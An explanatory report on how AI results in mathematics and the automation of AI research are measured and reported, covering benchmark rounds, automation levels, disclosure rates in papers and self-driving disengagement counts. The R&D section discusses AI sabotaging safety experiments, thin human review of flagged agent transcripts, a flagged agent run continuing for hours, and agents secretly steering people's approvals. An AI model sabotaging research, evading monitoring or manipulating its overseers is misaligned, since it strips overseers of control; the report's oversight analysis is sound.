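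The organisers ran the systems themselves in the second round, as *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes. Entrants handed over their software, and the organisers started each system on a fresh rented computer with ten new problems. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt, with no further human interaction. Entrants could use only publicly available models and had to let the organisers publish their code, outputs and logs. Thirty experts graded the solutions, two or three to each, without knowing which system had produced them.

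Abouzaid and colleagues describe the systems' autonomy as "not verified" in February and "near-guaranteed" in June. People still wrote the prompts and harnesses, but readers can inspect them. OpenAI's prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, for instance, was the same for every problem and contained no mathematics. Its instructions were to work very hard and give a complete and rigorous proof with careful citations.

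The conditions were still not perfectly equal. One academic harness, ProofCouncil, returned nothing for Problem 6 because of a technical fault, while ChatGPT's answer to the same problem came from a separate retry. Timeouts corrupted at least four of the model calls made by a harness from Princeton. All these faults are in the published record, so readers can allow for them.

The stricter rules also limited who took part. The journalist Howlett reported in Scientific American that only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to them. The organisers turned down offers to test internal models, which a mathematician told Nature was a pity. Companies had used such models for their most striking claims. The organisers kept a looser format for a separate community experiment in June and July. They asked for complete transcripts and a record of tokens or costs but did not verify autonomy.

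The third round, in October, used much the same procedure. According to First Proof (2026), each of the five systems had 24 hours and no human input. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models the systems used. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the number of correct answers, where an answer is correct if its average score is at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

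| System | Models used | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, queried directly | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

Three of the systems used GPT-6 Astra and solved nine, seven and four problems, so a claim that "Astra" solved some number of problems is hard to interpret without the name of the harness. Spending also differed. ProofCouncil spent $1,888 and the direct queries cost $36, so ProofCouncil's two extra correct answers cost over $900 each. Humanize spent about $2,000 and solved no problems.

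Siege submitted only five answers, three of them correct. Wrong answers now carried negative scores while blanks scored zero, so its low total may partly reflect caution. The table is also not a pure ranking of models because three of the systems, including the top two, could search the web during the test.

Comparisons between rounds are less reliable. First Proof notes that OpenAI's model solved two more problems in October than in June. The model had probably improved, but the problems were new, the page limit for human proofs had risen from eight to 12, and a numerical score had replaced the earlier verdicts.

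### Conditions for a fair comparison

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) states, in deliberately vague terms, that some tools will accomplish some research tasks with some rate of success, at some expense and with some human supervision. To compare claims from two organisations, a reader needs to know that each "some" refers to the same thing in both, or at least how they differ.

| Condition | February | June and October |
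|---|---|---|
| Same task | Yes | Yes, within each round |
| Same rule for human input | Yes, but entrants interpreted it differently | Yes, and the organisers ran the systems |
| Same number of tries | No limit | One, apart from technical retries |
| Same judges | No, mostly experts chosen by the entrants | Shared pool of referees, who did not know the systems' names |
| Same date | Roughly, except perhaps for Cursor | Yes, within a few days |
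| Compute reported | Not required | Yes |

The date matters partly because models improve from month to month and answers leak. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes a late attempt at the October problems by a system called Ansatz. Its developers took the problems from the published report, removed the passages that described the solutions, and kept the system offline. A language model then compared the results with the published answers but did not review the proofs. Although the procedure was careful, a score from it would not be comparable with the referees' scores.

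Organisations need a common unit for compute if their claims are to be compared. In February Feng and colleagues reported Aletheia's compute use as multiples of the amount used on an earlier Erdős problem. These figures show that Problem 7 took far more compute than the others, but another company cannot compare them with its own usage. Dollars are a better unit, although prices change and a company may pay less than its customers do for the same computation.

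Organisers can also fix the budget, as Adamczewski and Bloom did in their test on Erdős conjectures. They gave every model the same harness, which makes it easier to attribute differences in results to the model. First Proof let entrants bring their own harnesses and spend what they liked, so it compares complete systems.

The difficulty of the problems also determines how much a comparison can reveal. The First Proof problems all had known solutions of limited length, and in October each could be solved by at least one system. Adamczewski and Bloom's conjectures were far harder, and four models solved none of them in the main test. Those four might differ greatly in ability, but the test could not detect the difference.

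### Why real discoveries rarely qualify

A discovery can usually be made only once, so after a company publishes a proof, a rival can no longer attempt the problem under the same conditions. New problems with secret answers avoid this, but solving one is not a discovery, because somebody already knows the answer.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was a rare case in which claims from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, involved the same task and nearly the same date. But outsiders did not set the number of attempts or watch what people typed. Anthropic's figure of 14 million tokens and its claim of "no human input" could be compared with OpenAI's figures only if both companies counted failed runs and starting prompts the same way.

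Companies also choose which problems to attempt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined OpenAI's October release of results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given a model. The success rate was 9%, or about 6% counting only the 63% of results that OpenAI described as full solutions. An earlier OpenAI announcement had a rate of 45%. The lower rate does not necessarily mean that the model had become worse, because a list of easier problems would produce a higher rate. Only ten of the 372 results came with their prompts, so readers cannot compare the human contribution to the rest with anything.

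Laboratory tasks are hard to reproduce. A rival that wanted to repeat Anthropic's enzyme search would need the same DNA database, starting brief and laboratory access, and the answer is already public. In mathematics, First Proof tests only the last stage of research, when someone has already stated the question precisely. It leaves out choosing questions and developing new theories, and Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for testing these. An agent that did well in October might still need a lot of help to find a worthwhile question.

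Some comparison is still possible if organisations report their scores under several rules, as the table for Aletheia does. When two systems have the same task and judges, and one scores higher under the strictest rule than the other does under the loosest, it ranks higher whichever rule is applied to each. In February the systems' score ranges overlapped, so this method could not settle their order.

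Unsolved problems could also serve as a shared test. If OpenAI published the problems from its list of 4,000 that its model had failed to solve, other companies could try them without much risk of finding the answers online. The comparison would be lopsided because the test would include only problems that OpenAI's model had failed. A rival's success would show that its system could solve a problem that OpenAI's had not solved in its recorded attempts, but its failures would be very weak evidence of which system was better.

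Outsiders can test a company's internal model on new problems once it is publicly released. The released version may differ from the one that made an earlier discovery, but the test still allows a comparison with other companies' models under the same rules. First Proof plans its next round for the first half of January 2027.

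## How do AI companies report the human share of their own research?

An autonomy statement covers one paper, but AI companies also use research agents throughout their work on new models. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time, according to a company figure quoted in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). Nobody could usefully list every human intervention in that much work, and a grade for a single result, such as Google DeepMind's A2, doesn't describe a company's research as a whole. So some developers have begun to publish figures for whole categories of work.

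### Why governments want the figures

The Substack essay *Measuring AI R&D Automation* gives two main reasons for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and development. Progress could become much faster, bringing both benefits and dangerous capabilities sooner. People could also lose oversight of the research, and an AI system could then sabotage safety experiments or corrupt the training of later systems. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes the possible end point as recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The company says it has not reached this point.

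How much faster research becomes depends heavily on the work that people still do. Suppose AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast as before, and the rest takes as long as it always did. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

This is Amdahl's law, a 1967 rule about computer processors, which Pistillo and colleagues apply to AI companies. If AI did 26% of the work instantly, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would be ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. The last few human steps cause most of the remaining delay, so a company racing its competitors has a growing incentive to remove them. *p* is a share of the time a project takes, so a percentage of tasks can't simply go into the formula.

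Some policy proposals would attach consequences to these figures. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, suggests setting thresholds for automated AI R&D that is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move resources elsewhere, such as to new applications of AI. Regulators could apply such a threshold only if companies measured automation in the same way.

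### The levels and the list of tasks

The older measures are becoming less useful. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, so that percentage cannot rise much further. It also never covered decisions about which experiments to run.

In June, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, proposed grading AI's role in each research task instead, in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs, but its entry for computer scientists is far too general for this purpose, with tasks such as analysing problems to develop hardware and software solutions. Epoch AI's list has over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The "Run" category, for example, covers monitoring training runs, keeping large computing clusters healthy, and keeping models available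 to users. Epoch AI split a task in two if AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times, and made finer divisions around matters of judgement, such as whether to scale up a training method.

Each task gets an automation level, a grade for how much of the task AI carries out. Epoch AI numbered the levels 0 to 5, and Anthropic writes them as AL0 to AL5.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
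|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| AL1 | Occasional help, such as looking things up or polishing text | The work, much as before |
| AL2: assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
| AL3: collaborates | Large parts of the task, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the parts together |
| AL4: leads | Most of the task from start to finish, after a general request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the output |
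| AL5: autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

AL4 allows a lot of human help. If a researcher asks for an analysis, sends back four versions and approves the fifth, AI may still have led the task. Epoch AI rated its own tasks and called the method "quite subjective".

### Anthropic's 26 percent

Anthropic published levels of AI involvement in its own work in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Pistillo and colleagues quote it as reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D and that over 90% is at or above "AI collaborates". Claude was not fully autonomous in any part that the company measured. These figures imply that about two-thirds of the work was at the "AI collaborates" level (AL3), where people still make the decisions, and less than a tenth was below it.

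The share that Claude led had been under 1% six months earlier, in February. The rise is large, but measuring the share of work above a threshold can exaggerate a change. If a quarter of the work moved from the top of AL3 to the bottom of AL4, the share led by AI would rise by 25 percentage points even though people's daily work barely changed.

The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 headings, with 378 at the finest level averaging about 40 sampled tasks each. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels of AI contribution. IT之家 does not mention how Anthropic weighted the headings to reach the 26% in the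 headline.

A separate model does the grading, so no model grades its own account, but both models may misread the records in the same way. The records probably make AI's share of the work look larger than it is, since they capture nearly everything an agent does but miss most conversations between researchers. Anthropic could test the grading fairly easily by having people rate a few hundred tasks and publishing how often their ratings differed from Claude's.

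*ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open model for mathematics and search, relied entirely on human grading. Nine core contributors each rated 11 categories of their work from L1 to L5. Only one of the 99 ratings was L5. Experimentation and deployment reached L4, while the design of model architectures and learning algorithms was at L2. Staff may overrate their own importance, but the ratings show where people still did most of the work, which a single percentage would not show.

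The two scales look alike but differ at their highest levels. On this scale, an L4 agent works independently towards a goal that people set, and an L5 agent also chooses the goal. An agent that did a whole experiment alone to answer a researcher's question would be at L4 on this scale but could be at AL5 on Epoch AI's.

Anthropic's document also covers how people oversee the agents. The company's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people review around 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from this that people review at most one transcript in a million. This figure covers safety reviews on the company's most-used internal platform. Researchers presumably read much more of what their own agents produce, so the figure doesn't show that AL4 work goes unsupervised, though the 26% doesn't measure how carefully people supervise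 it.

### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

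A second report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), followed on November 18 and added data on agents, researchers' time, code and experiments. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
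| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate also varied by category. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These percentages can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%, even though Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI uses the same list of tasks. Suppose an agent analyses an experiment, a researcher corrects it once, and the agent finishes the job. Anthropic could count the task as led by AI, but it would not count as a success without human help. A success rate also doesn't show how many tasks people still do themselves. If researchers gave agents only the easiest monitoring jobs, agents could have a 79% success rate while doing only a small share of all the monitoring.

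OpenAI's figures for agent use are even further from measuring a human share. Its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour, so agents would account for 85% of all workdays. But ten agents trying the same fix add ten times as much effort as one, whether or not any of them succeeds. The heaviest use cost up to $23,000 a day in computing, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

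### How weighting changes the answer

A share of "the work" depends on how a company measures work. Imagine a small laboratory that does 100 tasks in a month.

| Kind of work | Level | Tasks | Staff hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults in code | AL4 | 60 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Watching one large training run | AL4 | 1 | 100 | 90,000 |
| Analysing results | AL3 | 25 | 200 | 4,000 |
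| Designing experiments | AL2 | 14 | 600 | 5,000 |
| **Share led by AI** | | **61%** | **20%** | **91%** |

All three percentages describe the same month, so someone can honestly report 20% to stress how much people still do or 91% to impress investors.

Each way of weighting the share has a weakness. A count of tasks, for example, depends on how finely someone divides the work. If the laboratory counted finding a fault and repairing it as two tasks, the share led by AI would rise from 61% to 76%.

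Staff hours better reflect how people spend their time, but the hours spent on a task fall as AI takes it over. Suppose that before the laboratory had agents, its staff spent 900 hours a month on faults and 300 on watching the training run, and the other work took as long as it does now. Weighted by those earlier hours, AI leads 60% of the work, compared with 20% by current hours. A fully automated task would take no staff time, so weighting by current hours would leave it out entirely.

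Compute is the least stable of the three because somebody must decide which task used it. The table assigns the 90,000 GPU-hours to the agent that watched the training run. If the laboratory assigned them to the people who designed the run, the share led by AI would fall from 91% to 1%.

Staff hours from a fixed earlier month seem to be the best weights for tracking one company over time, because only the levels then change. Comparing two companies would require the same task list and weights for both, and neither company's own mix of work is an obvious standard. If companies published the level and all three weights for each category, readers could do the calculation themselves.

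### Reporting by category and line of research

Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, ask for similar detail. They use "Handoff" to mean the process in which companies delegate all AI R&D to agents until no person is involved, and they cite companies that expect this to happen in 2027 or 2028. They want the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) to draw up a reporting standard quickly. Companies would give an automation level for each category of task and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

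The flag matters because an average can hide a line of research that runs almost without people. Suppose a company has ten lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. AI could lead two or three tasks in every line, or it could lead all the tasks in two lines and six tasks elsewhere. The company would report 26% either way, but in the second case agents could be improving part of the next model with people only approving the results.

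How often the flag appeared would depend on how a company drew the boundaries of each line of research. If it added one human-led budgeting task to every line, no line would qualify. A standard would therefore have to define both lines of research and tasks, and ideally include lines in which people lead only minor tasks.

Automation levels also leave out what agents are allowed to do. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report how much compute agents can spend on experiments at their own discretion, which big decisions the company reserves for people, and any case where an agent made one of those decisions anyway. Epoch AI's list includes decisions about which experiment to run next and what to include in the main model, but not about whether to relax the monitoring of agents. Outsiders would arguably most want a person to make that last decision.

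A person's signature on a decision is weak evidence that the person made it. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues don't give the rate for people with neutral agents, so it is hard to tell how much the agents influenced the choice. To measure this influence inside a company, they suggest planting flawed proposals among those that agents submit for approval, and reporting how many of the flawed ones people reject. American airport security tests screeners in a similar way, using software that adds images of fictitious weapons to their X-ray displays. People who know they may be tested probably pay more attention, so the results would make the company's human review look somewhat better than it is.

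They also propose reporting how long people take to deal with a problem. In one incident at OpenAI, monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Delays could be much longer in a crisis. At Anthropic's rate of about 50 human reviews a week, 5,000 flags would take nearly two years to clear, though the company could presumably assign more people.

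### What the law requires

Pistillo and colleagues found no law in force that requires companies to publish automation levels, and conclude that existing and proposed rules mostly don't require specific information about Handoff. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar requirements. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice have promised to give the EU's AI Office safety reports on their models. But reports written for a model's release don't usually describe how the company divided the research between people and agents.

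Anthropic and OpenAI publish their figures voluntarily. They can change the method or stop publishing at any time, including when the figures become most worrying.

California may be the first to require such reporting. On November 16, the state's Government Operations Agency sent the governor a report on strengthening California's AI safety laws. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it recommended mandatory reporting similar to Anthropic's. But a law that required companies to report only "the share of R&D led by AI" would let each company choose its own weights and graders.

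### Objections from companies and critics

Companies' main objection to publishing detailed figures is that it would help their rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much this concern can limit a report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. It could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

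The concern is reasonable, because if a company revealed that agents now led its work on a particular training method, competitors would know where to try agents next. But it applies much less to reporting a level for a broad category such as monitoring training runs, and OpenAI has already published success rates for such categories. Pistillo and colleagues propose letting companies give sensitive details to governments in confidence and having independent assessors check them. They doubt that voluntary access will be enough, partly because a planned check of how much compute Anthropic devoted to safety was dropped from METR's assessment midway. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and let them monitor these figures.

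A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, called the share of work done by AI a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does. In the imaginary laboratory, agents might make repairs so easy that staff ask for 300 in a month instead of 60. AI would then lead 89% of the tasks instead of 61%, though people would still do all their other work. Using fixed weights from an earlier month would prevent this jump but miss new kinds of work that only agents do.

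OpenAI warns that research has many bottlenecks and that overall progress probably won't keep up with its figures on agents, so it makes sense to report results beside the shares, as METR did. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought help from AI explained much of the increase. That estimate bears more directly on the pace of progress than the 26% does, but it doesn't show who was directing the work.

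People can disagree about what even good figures mean. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. They disagreed even though both organisations had access to extensive private data. A legal threshold would be open to the same kind of disagreement unless it specified in advance which measurements counted.

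Epoch AI raises a more basic problem with its own list, which describes how people do AI research today. Agents may not need to write a memo summarising their results, for instance, if they can share information another way. Memo writing would then stay at a low automation level indefinitely because neither humans nor agents would be doing it. If agents found a very different way to improve models, the list could miss most of the work.

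## Do authors comply, and what did earlier reporting rules achieve?

Scientists writing papers mostly report on themselves, as AI companies do when they publish figures on their own research. Many journals ask scientists to disclose AI's part in the work, but few check the answers. The accuracy of the record therefore depends heavily on what people stand to gain or lose by being honest.

*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, the report on the Banach space project, warns that mathematicians who disclose AI help will be at a disadvantage if colleagues value AI-assisted theorems less and cannot detect undisclosed help. The danger is greatest for early-career researchers, whose chances of a job or fellowship may depend on one or two results. Researchers may also keep their best ideas away from AI for fear of losing the credit if the model makes the decisive step.

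*The Disclosure Tax* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2026) describes mathematicians who use AI every day and recommend it to colleagues but hesitate to mention using it in their papers, mostly because they think readers might judge them for it.

Companies that sell AI have the opposite incentive. A proof is a better advertisement if the model found it alone, so companies are likely to leave out the people who wrote the prompts or chose the problem. Simanaitis (2026) quotes a New York Times interview with Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing at Leiden University who co-wrote the Leiden Declaration. Ochigame complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the methods, human-written prompts, training data or computing resources behind its latest proof. Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind note that mathematicians can also gain publicity by overstating AI's role. The same person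 could plausibly understate a model's help in a job application and overstate it to a journalist.

These two kinds of misreporting need different remedies. An ordinary AI disclosure addresses the first because it describes what the machine did. To correct an exaggerated autonomy claim, readers need to know what people did, which most disclosure rules do not require authors to report. Nearly all the available compliance figures concern the first kind.

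### How many papers disclose AI use?

He and Bu (2025) found the lowest disclosure rate, in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*. They looked at 5,114 leading journals, about 70% of which had a policy on authors' use of AI in January 2025. Nearly all of those policies allowed AI and required authors to declare it. He and Bu then searched the full text of a sample of papers. Of the 75,172 published since 2023, only 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed in the methods or acknowledgements that AI had helped with the writing.

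The figures for mathematics in 2026 are far higher.

| Papers | Date | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Journal papers in many fields | 2023 to early 2025 | 0.1% |
| Mathematics preprints | April 2026 | 4% |
| Mathematics preprints | August 2026 | 25% |
| Preprints in two areas of mathematics | September 14–18, 2026 | 40% |
| New mathematics papers | November 2026 | About half |

The April and August figures are from Abrishami's analysis for Epoch AI, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. The September figure is from De Bie's *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), and Quanta Magazine reported the last figure.

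The 500-fold difference between the first and last rows does not mean that researchers became 500 times more honest. The dates are up to almost four years apart, and in that time AI went from polishing English to proving theorems. He and Bu covered many fields and counted only help with writing, whereas the mathematics figures cover one field and include help with the research itself. Journal papers also appear months after they are written, while a preprint can be online the same week. Even within He and Bu's sample, the rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025.

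Both figures are shares of all papers, including those whose authors had nothing to disclose, so they don't measure compliance. November's disclosure rate of one half could mean that half of all mathematicians used AI and all of those disclosed it, or that all mathematicians used it and only half disclosed it.

He and Bu tried to estimate how many papers contained undisclosed AI writing from changes in vocabulary. For early 2025, they calculated that about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI writing for every one that disclosed it, which implies that roughly 17% of papers had such signs. The method works only for large groups of papers and cannot distinguish light editing from whole paragraphs of machine text. Many publishers do not require authors to report light editing, so some of the 39 papers without a disclosure probably broke no rule.

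He and Bu also found that AI writing grew equally fast in journals with and without policies. They take this as a sign that the policies have largely failed, but only 27 of the 5,114 journals banned AI, and requiring disclosure was unlikely to reduce use. The disclosures are better evidence of whether the policies worked. About 70% of the journals had a policy, and two-thirds of the disclosing papers were in those journals. This is roughly what one would expect if the policies had made no difference to disclosure, at least if journals in both groups published similar numbers of papers per journal.

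Later estimates of use are much higher. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Kobak, 2026) estimates that 89% of open-access biomedical papers had excess AI vocabulary by the end of 2025. *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* (Abrishami) reports that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model. The two samples differ, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. In astronomy, the blog post *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026) discusses a study which found that more than half of recent papers had AI help with the writing and a tiny fraction declared it. The blog's author, a journal editor, adds that authors who do declare it tend to understate how much they used.

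Estimating how many papers contain too many words typical of AI writing requires knowing how common those words would be if language models did not exist. Nobody has been able to observe that since November 2022, and the astronomers acknowledge this weakness, which all such estimates share.

De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, avoided the problem by reading the papers, and over five days in September opened all 152 new preprints in classical analysis and representation theory.

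| Statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |

The 85 papers that don't mention AI use are hard to interpret, because presumably some of their authors used none and saw no reason to say so, while others used it without disclosing it. De Bie recommends that authors who used no AI state this, which would make the absence of a statement informative. The existing statements also vary in quality. "Proofreading", for example, can mean fixing commas or checking a proof, and some authors refuse to name the model they used.

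De Bie then e-mailed every paper's authors, around 300 people, and asked those without a statement to add one. By mid-October 33 replies had arrived, and several authors had promised to include a statement in their next revision. De Bie had planned to continue for two weeks but stopped after one because the work took so long.

### An experiment with a disclosure form

Some authors may leave things out because they do not know what to report. Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026), in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, tested this with an online form called DAISY. Under six headings, from brainstorming to proofreading, authors rate the level of AI help as none, low, medium or high. Other fields cover the tools, the data authors gave them and how people reviewed the output. DAISY then generates a disclosure statement that the author can edit.

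Thirty-one researchers took part. Most used AI often, but 16 had never written a disclosure. Each picked a paper they had worked on and wrote a disclosure for it without help. They then filled in the form and edited the disclosure it produced. Ahmetoglu and colleagues scored every disclosure for six elements that publishers commonly ask for.

| Element | Written without the form | Generated by the form | After editing |
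|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the tool | 48% | 81% | 77% |
| Version | 19% | 42% | 42% |
| Purpose | 77% | 84% | 77% |
| Where in the paper | 16% | 81% | 74% |
| Extent of use | 13% | 74% | 71% |
| Authors' responsibility for the content | 16% | 81% | 77% |
| **Average number of elements, out of 6** | **1.90** | **4.42** | **4.19** |

Some of this improvement was inevitable, because the form has fields for what the score measures. But before writing their first statement, participants had read a definition that named every element except the extent of use, and still only 16% said where in the paper they had used AI. Most journals offer written guidance, which achieved little here compared with a separate box for each item.

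Participants also kept most of what the form added, though they were free to delete it. Their average comfort with using the statement in a real paper rose from 6.7 to 8.0 out of 10 after editing, but the differences between the three versions were not statistically significant. Fifteen preferred the edited version, nine their own original and seven the unedited output.

One participant first reported using GPT-4o for grammar. After filling in the form, the same participant reported using ChatGPT 5.2, a different model, for language improvements across most of the manuscript, some drafting or rewriting, and help with several figures or tables. The form evidently prompted a much fuller account, but "ChatGPT 5.2" was also the example printed in it, and Ahmetoglu and colleagues acknowledge that their examples may have influenced the answers.

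The experiment shows that forms produce fuller statements, but not whether those statements are more accurate, because nobody compared them with records of what participants had done. Everyone also wrote the unaided statement first, and a second attempt might have been better even without the form. About half the participants worked in computing or in the study of how people use computers. Participants were writing for practice, with no editor or hiring committee to read the result, so the experiment provides a lot of evidence about forgetfulness and uncertainty but very little about deliberate concealment.

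The standard wording that some journals provide would not score especially well on the same scale. *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) reproduces the Journal of Econometrics example, which has blanks for the tool and the reason for using it, followed by a sentence in which the authors take responsibility. A perfectly completed statement would cover three of the six elements, but would omit the tool's version, where the author used it, and how much.

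### Should disclosure be voluntary?

Hosseini, Gordijn and their co-authors once supported mandatory disclosure but changed their minds about AI help with writing. In their 2025 paper, they consider three purposes a mandate could serve: preventing researchers from taking credit for a machine's work, helping readers evaluate the text, and helping editors apply their policies. They think a mandate serves none of these purposes well. Writing software is becoming so ordinary that it deserves no more credit than the post office that delivers a study's samples. Readers would need to know which sentences the AI had changed, and authors can seldom say. Editors have little use for the information, since no journal bans AI polishing.

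They also think a mandate could do harm. A reviewer who learns that an author used AI to improve the English may guess that English is the author's second language and mark the paper down. They prefer a voluntary checkbox on the submission form, with the answer visible only after publication.

This is a good argument for not requiring authors to report AI help with grammar, but most of it does not apply to research. The post office comparison fails when a model supplies the main idea of a proof, as 6.2 Astra did for the spanning tree algorithm. Authors also don't face the same difficulty in saying what the AI did, because it is usually easier to establish that a model proposed the key lemma than who chose a particular adjective.

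Hosseini and colleagues also argue that a mandate can increase transparency only if somebody can enforce it. This objection does apply to research, because an AI's mathematical idea is even harder to detect than its prose, since the author can write it up in their own words. The problem is serious but not decisive. Journals forbid invented data even though they can't detect most of it, and the rule at least means that nobody can claim to have done nothing wrong when a case comes to light.

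SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms, had a disclosure rule, and its experience suggests that the details of a mandate matter. Kretschmer, who served on the committee that chose the papers and wants detailed disclosures to be mandatory, describes the rule as too vague to be useful. Authors who broke it were rarely disciplined, and few of those who obeyed it gave enough detail to help a reviewer. At least 12 of the 42 papers in Kretschmer's pile were poor and relied heavily on AI. One group admitted in its reply to reviewers that it had never read its own submission. The group was testing whether generated papers could get past human reviewers, and planned to train its system on the reviewers' comments.

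Requiring more detail would not have stopped this group, which was deliberately deceiving the reviewers, but a clear rule with a penalty would have made it simple to reject the paper. The case also shows a limit to hiding disclosures until after publication, because reviewers need to know whether a human has checked the proof, even if they don't need to know who polished the English.

Existing penalties target unchecked AI output rather than missing disclosures. The preprint server arXiv can suspend authors for a year if they submit such output, CERN Courier (2026) reports. The evidence has to be beyond dispute, such as references to papers that do not exist or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. This catches careless authors, but not someone who deletes the note, corrects the references and never mentions the AI.

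More journals are about to require a statement. Springer told the editors of De Bie's journal that it would require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026.

Autonomy claims are easier to regulate than ordinary AI use because authors want readers to notice them. A journal can refuse to print "no human input" unless the authors supply the starting prompt, an intervention log and the number of runs. Authors who would rather not supply these can leave the claim out. The journal would need no detection software, and it could still keep disclosure of writing help voluntary.

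### California's count of human takeovers

California's reporting rules for self-driving cars were an earlier attempt to count human interventions in the work of an autonomous machine. From September 2014, companies testing these cars on the state's public roads had to send the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) an annual report of their disengagements, the moments when a car left self-driving mode. They counted a disengagement only if the technology failed or safety required the test driver to take over immediately. They also reported how far they had driven in self-driving mode. Every year, journalists ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

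The regulations defined a disengagement, but the companies decided which events met the definition. Google's first report covered 424,331 miles and listed 341 disengagements. Google explained that its cars switched in and out of self-driving mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. It used computer simulations of what would have happened if the driver had not taken over to decide which takeovers had been necessary for safety. The method was thoughtful, but it was Google's own, and a company that reported every takeover would have looked far worse with an identical car.

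Apple's reported disengagement rate fell sharply when it changed which events it counted. Until mid-2018 it reported practically every takeover and software disengagement, more than one per mile. It then reported only "important" ones, those that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation, and listed 28 in about 56,000 miles, or one every 2,000 miles. The cars may have improved that summer, but surely not enough to explain so large a drop.

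The roads also differed. A mile in the centre of San Francisco has more cyclists, delivery vans and double-parked cars than a mile in a quiet suburb, but both counted equally in the totals.

Small numbers of disengagements made the rankings even less reliable. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu reported six disengagements in 108,300 miles, or one every 18,050 miles. Waymo, formerly Google's project, reported 110 in about 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,219. Baidu therefore ranked ahead of Waymo. But a company with Waymo's rate would average about eight disengagements over Baidu's distance, and would have six or fewer about 29% of the time by chance.

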